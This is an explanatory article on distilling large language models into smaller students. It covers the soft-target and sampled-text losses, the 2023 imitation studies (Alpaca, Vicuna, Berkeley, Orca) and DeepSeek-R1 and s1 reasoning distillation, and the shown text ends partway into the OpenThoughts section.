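# Distilling frontier model outputs into small agentic models

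## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually more capable and more expensive to run. Researchers at Google named the method in 2015, when they used it to compress large networks for recognising digits and speech into smaller ones. Most people now use the term for any training of a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote, including answers, reasoning and the commands an agent issues as it works through a task.

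Developers routinely distil their own models. Disputes arise when an outsider sends a large number of questions to another company's commercial model, keeps the replies and trains a model on them. Providers have long forbidden this in their terms when the aim is to build a competing model, and in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of doing it. How far an outsider can get depends on how much of the teacher model's output they see and on what the student model could already do before training.

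### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps for each new token.

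Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and a program adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has had little practice carrying out requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides that practice. It uses the same next-token objective on a far smaller set of examples, typically requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

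*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code. The team pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of material rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, a stage called "midtraining", and on another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. After these stages, they ran SFT, then a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL.

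An agent is a model inside a harness, software that finds the commands or tool calls in the model's text, runs them and appends the results. The model then reads the results and writes its next step. Because an agent's actions are strings of tokens, a method that trains a model to write like its teacher can also train it to act like its teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it assigns to "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only "BMW", so they trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

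For a language model, write q(k) for the teacher's probability that the next token is k, and p(k) for the student's. The loss at one position in the text is

L(soft) = −Σₖ q(k) · ln p(k)

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. Training adds this up over all positions and adjusts the student to make the total smaller. At each position the loss is lowest when p equals q.

When the teacher is almost certain, the small probabilities hardly affect the sum, although they hold most of the interesting information. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits of both models by a "temperature" above 1 during training, which flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Language models seem not to need this. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at a temperature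 of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

In early experiments on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In speech recognition, they trained a network on only 3% of the data. Its accuracy peaked at 44.5% with ordinary labels and reached 57.0% with soft targets, close to the 58.9% achieved with all the data.

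### Training on sampled text

A distiller who sees only the teacher's text has no q(k) to put in the sum. All that remains is the token y that the teacher happened to write, and the loss shrinks to

L(sample) = −ln p(y)

This is the ordinary SFT loss, with the teacher's text in place of a human's.

Suppose the text so far is "To see which files changed, run git", and only three tokens can follow. For each token, the last two columns of the table give the target probability minus the student's own. This difference is the direction and relative size of the push that one training step exerts on the student's logit for that token.

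| Next token | Teacher | Student | Loss if the teacher writes it | Push from the full distribution | Push if the teacher writes "status" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| status | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| diff | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| show | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The usual measure of the distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural:

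0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

If the teacher writes "status", the sampled loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. This measures something different from the divergence, which is 0.085. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the sampled loss is 0.887, which is the divergence plus 0.802 for the teacher's own unpredictability (its entropy). Even a perfect student would incur the entropy part of the loss. Nathan Lambert gives the general identity in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Since the teacher's entropy is fixed, reducing the average sampled loss reduces the divergence by the same amount.

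So sampling moves the student in the right direction on average, but a single sample reveals little about the teacher's probabilities. The token "status" alone doesn't show whether the teacher gave it a probability of 70% or 99%, or that "diff" was twice as likely as "show". Individual samples can also mislead. Three times in ten, the teacher writes "diff" or "show", and the training step then raises the probability of a token that the student already overrates. A hundred draws at this point would give about 20 cases of "diff", give or take 4, and about 10 of "show", give or take 3, which begins to reveal the pattern. But two long texts soon diverge, so a distiller normally gets one draw per context and has to compensate by training on more text.

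A student trained on a large volume of its teacher's text can do well without the teacher's probabilities, at least in machine translation. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word with one trained only on the teacher's translations. For English to German, the teacher translated the whole training set of about four million sentences, once each. In a German–English check, the single most readily found translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The student trained on plain text still did better than the word-by-word student on English to German, and about as well on a smaller Thai–English task. These results may not carry over to open-ended work, because translation is a narrow task with the source sentence always in view.

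### API access and open weights

Access to a model's probabilities depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and record the full set of logits at every token, or just the largest few to save storage. Outsiders reach a closed model through an API, a paid interface that accepts requests from their programs and returns mostly text. Many papers, including *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), call the first setting "white-box" and the second "black-box". Most frontier models do not expose their logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which leaves SFT on the teacher's text as the practical option.

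Model providers restrict access to the token probabilities used in the technical form of distillation. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities are unavailable for requests that use reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability settings among those ignored by its service for requests in OpenAI's format. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Google's Vertex AI service would return probabilities for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each step. These are a small part of a model's vocabulary, but often the part that matters. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, therefore slightly overstates the restriction in writing that the technical form of distillation is impossible through an API.

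Probabilities from an outside model would be awkward to use in any case. Lambert points out that token-by-token matching often requires both models to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Models from different companies usually cut text differently. Plain text doesn't have this restriction, so a student can train on the writing of any teacher.

### Answers, reasoning traces and trajectories

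The simplest output to collect is the teacher's final answer, which the distiller pairs with its prompt and adds directly to the SFT data. The distiller can also ask the teacher which of two replies is better, or have it grade one reply against a list of criteria, and use the result in preference training or as a reward in RL.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. It is longer than the answer and shows how the teacher got there, so each problem yields far more tokens to learn from. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts Alpaca, a well-known 2023 set of answers, at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, at about 10 billion. Traces mostly enter at the SFT stage, but Ettinger and colleagues also put some into midtraining, so the base model had already trained on them when post-training began. Closed providers now restrict access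 to their models' traces. OpenAI's API supplies reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, and Anthropic offers summaries. Many distillers have turned to open-weight teachers, which give them the whole trace.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2025) defines it as a repeated cycle of thought, action and observation. The teacher writes a thought ("I should test this function"), then an action (the code that tests it), and the environment returns an observation (such as an error message), which the teacher reads before writing its next thought. Trajectories are also used in SFT, where the student learns to predict the thoughts and actions but not the observations.

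Trajectories are harder for a provider to hide than reasoning. When a model uses a customer's own tools, the customer's software has to execute the calls, as OpenAI explains to developers, so the provider must send each call in readable form. A distiller who supplies the harness and the tasks therefore gets every such call and its result, even when the provider encrypts or withholds the reasoning in between.

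### What the student still costs

Teacher text does little good without a competent base model to train on it, and someone has to pay for that model. Ettinger and colleagues reported that the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in their family took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, and SFT, preference training and RL together took the other nine. Good teacher text could have shortened only those nine days. Starting from a base model released by another developer would have saved roughly five-sixths of the time.

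The bill also excludes the cost of generating the teacher's text. Lambert, who worked on the project, says in Interconnects that the team spent millions of processor-hours generating synthetic data on a government supercomputer and on donated cloud credits. The 56-day training run took about 1.4 million processor-hours on different hardware, so generating the data may have taken as much computing as the training. A distiller who uses an API pays for the teacher's tokens as they are generated and needs no large cluster to produce them, which is why Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. The shortcut does not work for RL, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those accounts for most of the expense.

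Busbridge and colleagues tested whether distillation could reduce the compute needed for pretraining. They trained students of up to 12.6 billion parameters to match a teacher's full next-token probabilities from the start. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining only up to a certain compute budget, which rises with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities over billions of tokens, which in practice requires access to its weights.

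A developer that distils its own model easily meets these conditions, because it has the teacher's weights and can give both models the same tokenizer. In the statement that accused the Chinese companies, Anthropic wrote that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers. Google's Gemma models learned from a teacher during pretraining. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose developers used newer forms of teacher–student training, including on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Xiaomi and DeepSeek first trained several specialist models, then distilled them into one. A student can also overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a time, and Lambert, writing as an outsider,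 attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus.

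## Alpaca, Vicuna and the 2023 test of imitation

In the spring of 2023, outsiders made the first well-known attempts to distil a commercial chatbot, using only its final answers. The students, teachers and base models have been out of date for years, and their scores are no guide to current systems. The attempts still matter because researchers at Berkeley concluded from them that cheap students in general copy their teacher's writing style without gaining its abilities. Some of the premises behind that conclusion no longer hold.

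### How Stanford built Alpaca

An academic group that wanted its own chatbot in early 2023 needed a strong base model and good examples to train it on. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. For the examples, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a method from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) for getting a model to write its own training data.

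Wang and colleagues began with 175 handwritten tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. A program picked eight instructions from the pool, mostly human-written ones, and GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions. GPT-3 then wrote an input for each new task, if the task needed one, and an answer. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then a matching input, because otherwise it kept producing the same kind of input. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The program threw out malformed examples and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool, added the rest, and repeated the process. It ended with about 52,000 instructions.

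One of the researchers checked 200 examples from this data and found only 54% valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on the data nevertheless raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, against 40.8 for a version that OpenAI had trained with human help. Before the training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so it could learn the form of a reply even from flawed examples. The gains in human ratings had almost levelled off by 16,000 instructions, but the student did 10% better when the team had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, rewrite the answers in the training data.

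Taori and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instructions and their answers, starting from the same 175 tasks, for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost under $100.

The five student authors then compared replies from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The instructions covered everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, where users mostly want a fluent reply. Alpaca was weaker on facts. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974, and Taori and colleagues noted that the model often invented facts, even compared with its teacher. They restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because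 OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

### Vicuna's 90%

About two weeks later, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, built *Vicuna* (2023) without using the API. They collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT and trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chatbot's side of each, so the student learned from whole conversations. Training cost around $300 and took a day on eight A100s, or 192 processor-hours. By LMSYS's count, Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours to pretrain the base model.

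LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but described the evaluation in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific". The team used GPT-4 to help produce 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 then read pairs of answers and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna totalled 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

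The percentage means less than it seems to. LLaMA without fine-tuning, which often failed to follow the instruction at all, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, which by the same arithmetic is 74% of Vicuna's quality. Vicuna's total also depended on which model GPT-4 compared it with, falling from 704 against Alpaca to 638 against ChatGPT. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

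The LMSYS team soon examined its judge, GPT-4, more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. But on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, or three times when given a reference solution. GPT-4 could predict which reply a person would prefer reasonably well, but it was poor at judging whether an answer was correct. Vicuna won 47.5% of its comparisons in the humanities and 18% in mathematics.

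AI judges still have this weakness. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident, authoritative answers, even when they are wrong, among their known biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's model may fail for another's.

In 2023 many people took the early results at face value. Wolfe, in *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution*, quotes a Google memo that described open developers doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. In April, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) reported that a Berkeley group's LLaMA-based chatbot at least tied with ChatGPT in over half of cases. By May, members of the same group had argued against taking such results at face value.

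### The Berkeley experiments

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a series of student models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to see what imitation improved. To imitate ChatGPT in general, they combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. They trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this mixture.

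About 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them. GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave slightly lower ratings that followed the same pattern. The researchers had left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check them.

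The results were very different on tests with fixed answers. The team used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (facts that Wikipedia covers), HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school maths problems). On all four, the 13-billion-parameter student stayed level or got worse as the imitation data grew. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

To explain the gap between raters' judgments and test scores, Gudibande and colleagues measured style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt did so 83% of the time, so the student nearly matched ChatGPT's consistency with itself. The share of student replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens of training data.

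One of the paper's examples shows how this misleads a rater. The student was asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Like ChatGPT, it opened with an overview, numbered the differences and closed with a summary. But its first point, that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, was wrong because REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who has never studied machine learning would notice the tidy list and confident tone but not the error.

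The researchers also tried imitating ChatGPT on one task at a time. For factual questions, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. For summarisation, they collected its summaries of 200,000 passages. The last column of the table measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
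| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | General mixture | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Single task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | General mixture | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Single task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | n/a | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, training on single-task data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT, while training on the general mixture lowered the student's score by 5 points. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that distilling one behaviour is far more feasible than distilling the whole model. The summarisation results support this conclusion less clearly, since the smaller student got most of its gain from the general mixture.

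The 6,000 trivia answers are also unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test, so the single-task student probably improved mainly by getting better at producing facts that LLaMA had already learned. Format may also partly explain the decline with the general mixture. The researchers suspected a clash between chatty training data and the tests, which in this case require answers of only a word or two.

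Zheng and colleagues got a different result on MMLU with similar data. When they trained LLaMA 7B on 370 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, its score rose from 35.2 to 47.1. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 47.0 to 52.1, still far below the 70.0 of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the free ChatGPT. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on only 4.8 million tokens. It scored 37.3 on MMLU, but GPT-4 rated its conversation 5.95 out of 10, up from 2.74 for the base model. Training on 77 times as much data raised that rating only to 6.00, but raised the MMLU score by almost ten points. So the student picked up the style almost at once, while its other abilities improved slowly. The Berkeley team may have missed some of that slower gain by stopping at 150 million tokens, though differences in training method could also explain why the results differ.

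### From the results to the conclusion

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. ChatGPT's base model had learned far more than LLaMA, and the imitation data, perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, was too small to make up the difference. It could even do harm, because training a student to state facts its base model never learned teaches it to guess. They concluded that open developers should build better base models, and that a company with a strong one has an advantage that rivals cannot remove by cheap imitation.

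Gudibande and colleagues also argued that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the other's behaviour without paying for the other's training data. They thought companies that fine-tune somebody else's base model on proprietary data were comparatively exposed to imitation. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) similarly named a powerful pretrained model and a varied set of instructions as conditions for success.

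They also listed reasons for caution. Their student models were trained with SFT alone, and the teacher might have been more useful as a source of feedback for RL. They collected data with simple methods, and better-chosen questions might have yielded more. ChatGPT's scores might have been inflated if its training data included the test questions.

### Orca's reply

In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft responded in *Orca* that the problem was the data. Earlier student models had trained mostly on short answers to simple requests, with little of the reasoning included. They took tasks from FLAN, a large collection of academic exercises, and added instructions telling the teacher model to explain its answers, for instance by working step by step. They trained a 13-billion-parameter student on about 5 million ChatGPT replies, then on 1 million from GPT-4. On Big-Bench Hard,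 a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score and matched ChatGPT's, but stayed well behind GPT-4's.

Orca was the same size as the larger Berkeley student models, so a 13-billion-parameter model could clearly gain more from a teacher than they had. But Gudibande and colleagues had written that matching ChatGPT broadly might take an extremely large and far more varied dataset, and Orca's had more than fifty times as many examples as theirs. Academic exercises also resemble reasoning tests much more closely than ShareGPT conversations do, so Orca was partly a case of the narrower imitation that had worked at Berkeley. Orca refuted the pessimism about what imitation data could achieve, but it didn't show that the base model was unimportant.

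### The premises with newer models and data

The premise that free base models are weak was the first to become outdated. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model, which anyone can download, has about two and a half times as many parameters and was trained on more than five times as much text. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so Olmo 3 took about 13 times as much. A distiller today therefore starts much closer to the case in the second half of the Berkeley argument, where imitation is easy.

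Researchers took longer to settle whether fine-tuning can teach anything beyond style. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, agreed with the Berkeley team. They trained several newer base models on Alpaca's data and similar datasets and found no gain in knowledge or skill. When they adjusted all of a model's parameters, it tended to borrow wrong details from training examples on related subjects. But they studied single-turn chat, and warned against extending the finding to fine-tuning for a particular ability.

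Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested that other kind of fine-tuning. The hypothesis in their title holds that post-training teaches little except style and format. They trained Llama-3 8B on growing numbers of maths problems and questions that need several steps. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

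P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Stronger base models stayed ahead throughout.

They then fine-tuned the same base model on 1,000 examples of either general chat or school maths. The chat version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the maths version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to those same problems, it preferred the chat version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. This is an extreme case of the Berkeley finding about raters. It also shows how much the content of the examples matters, since the base model and the number of examples were the same. The maths examples came from an existing dataset, so the experiment concerns SFT in general, but distillation on sampled text uses the same loss.

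*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quantifies both sides of the dispute by measuring how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a small open model, scored at best 58.4% on maths problems, and needed about six gigabytes of added information to do so. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and adding more than roughly a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training made existing ability far easier to reach, as the Berkeley argument held, but it also raised the best score the model could achieve.

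Style and ability are harder to separate when the teacher's text includes its reasoning, because a student that copies the habit of writing out steps also does more computation before it answers. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces made distillation work far better than it had in 2023. The students averaged 90.0% on six reasoning tasks, compared with 85.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

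Hu and colleagues nevertheless called their main finding "mimicry". The teacher wrote more on problems that take people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.53 for the ordinary versions of the student models and only 0.34 for the students, which wrote about 2.4 times as much as usual whatever the difficulty. The students had copied the teacher's length but not its tendency to write more on harder problems, yet they still got more answers right than the ordinary versions.

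A student that has learned only the form of reasoning may also be a useful starting point for RL, although the Berkeley student models were trained only with SFT. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal SFT was enough to teach the format and that RL then improved the reasoning.

Copying also occurs in agents, where its value is easier to check because a wrong command fails however confident the text around it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on its trajectories, on real software bugs, using automated tests to check the fixes. The student used all the same types of action as the teacher, but with less variety. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so its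 resemblance to the teacher was nearly the same whether or not the fix worked.

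## Distilled reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning traces made it much easier to distill a model's ability as well as its style. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller models distilled from it. The largest of the six had about a tenth of R1's 671 billion parameters. All six beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard chatbot model, at competition mathematics.

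### How DeepSeek made its students

DeepSeek began with RL on problems whose answers a program could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this alone raised its base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. With no worked examples to imitate, the model produced traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore started again from a few thousand readable examples, ran RL, and used the resulting checkpoint to write training data.

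DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. That is nearly 30 times as much text as the Berkeley team's largest imitation set.

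DeepSeek then fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples using only SFT, although it expected RL to improve the students further. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
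|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

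DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, outperformed the best closed models that did not write long reasoning, but only in mathematics. DeepSeek called this result remarkable. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher, with 79.2% on the AIME mathematics exam. On both science and programming, the small model was 16 points behind GPT-4o.

The students' actual teacher, the checkpoint that wrote their reasoning examples, was also slightly weaker than R1. It scored 74.0% on AIME, a mathematics test, and 70.7% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of it in mathematics but was almost 9 points behind in science, which requires more factual knowledge. That fits the Berkeley argument that most of a student's knowledge comes from its base model.

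### Distillation against RL on the same model

A small model can also be trained to reason with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, training it on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size scored 26, 7 and 17 points higher, respectively.

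RL did even less for smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in early experiments on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. RL worked better in a later attempt on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%, and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%.

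These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher, a very large model that had to be trained with RL before there were any traces to copy. DeepSeek also started RL directly from the base model, so the experiment doesn't show how well RL would have worked after some SFT. But for an outsider who can download R1 without paying for its training, distillation was clearly the better use of a small budget. DeepSeek expected that advances beyond the existing frontier might still need stronger base models and more RL.

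### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most about 10 bits of information. DeepSeek's average mathematics example had 6,094 tokens. Write x for the problem, z₁ to z_T for the tokens of the trace and a for the answer. The SFT loss on one example is then

L = −Σₜ ln p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) − ln p(a | x, z₁ … z_T)

A student model trained only on answers has to learn p(a | x), which means going from the problem directly to the solution. When it is trained on reasoning traces, it learns thousands of small steps, each fairly predictable from the text before it, and most of the problem is worked out before it reaches the answer.

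Training on traces also teaches the student to write out steps when it answers, which gives it more computation and lets it reuse intermediate results. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because no attempt could build on the others.

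*DeepSeek-R1* points out that human solutions tend to omit reflection and checking, which are an important part of the reasoning process. A textbook proof has no wrong turns, so a student model trained on textbook proofs never sees how to recover from one. In one trace DeepSeek published, the model squares both sides of an equation, writes "Wait", and goes back to the start to check its approach.

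### A thousand examples

Soon after R1's release, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated in *s1* how few reasoning traces would be enough for distillation. They collected 59,029 questions and used the API to get answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning at the time. After removing badly formatted examples, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

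Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, which costs about $14 at $2 per processor-hour. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME.

The choice of examples mattered. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on a set chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000, but took more than 50 times as much compute. These differences are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. The reported 95% interval for the effect of using the full set instead of the chosen 1,000 ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

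The team also made the model reason for longer by deleting its signal to stop and adding the word "Wait", which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores came mostly from cutting the model's reasoning short, which lowers its score, and much less from extending it. The second version of s1 supports this criticism, since adding "Wait" to its traces once or twice left its AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 scores unchanged.

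For that second version, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. Without any added "Wait", the AIME 2025 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, about level with the 49.6% listed for DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, which had trained on 800 times as many examples. On AIME 2024, the new version scored 56.7%, while the same paper lists DeepSeek's student at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, so the gap depends on whose measurement is used. Long traces make such scores unstable. The researchers saw runs with identical settings match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token and end with different answers.

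### The OpenThoughts3 experiments

In *OpenThoughts*, a larger academic project, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe step by step in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each experiment, they generally built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on it, and judged the set by the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

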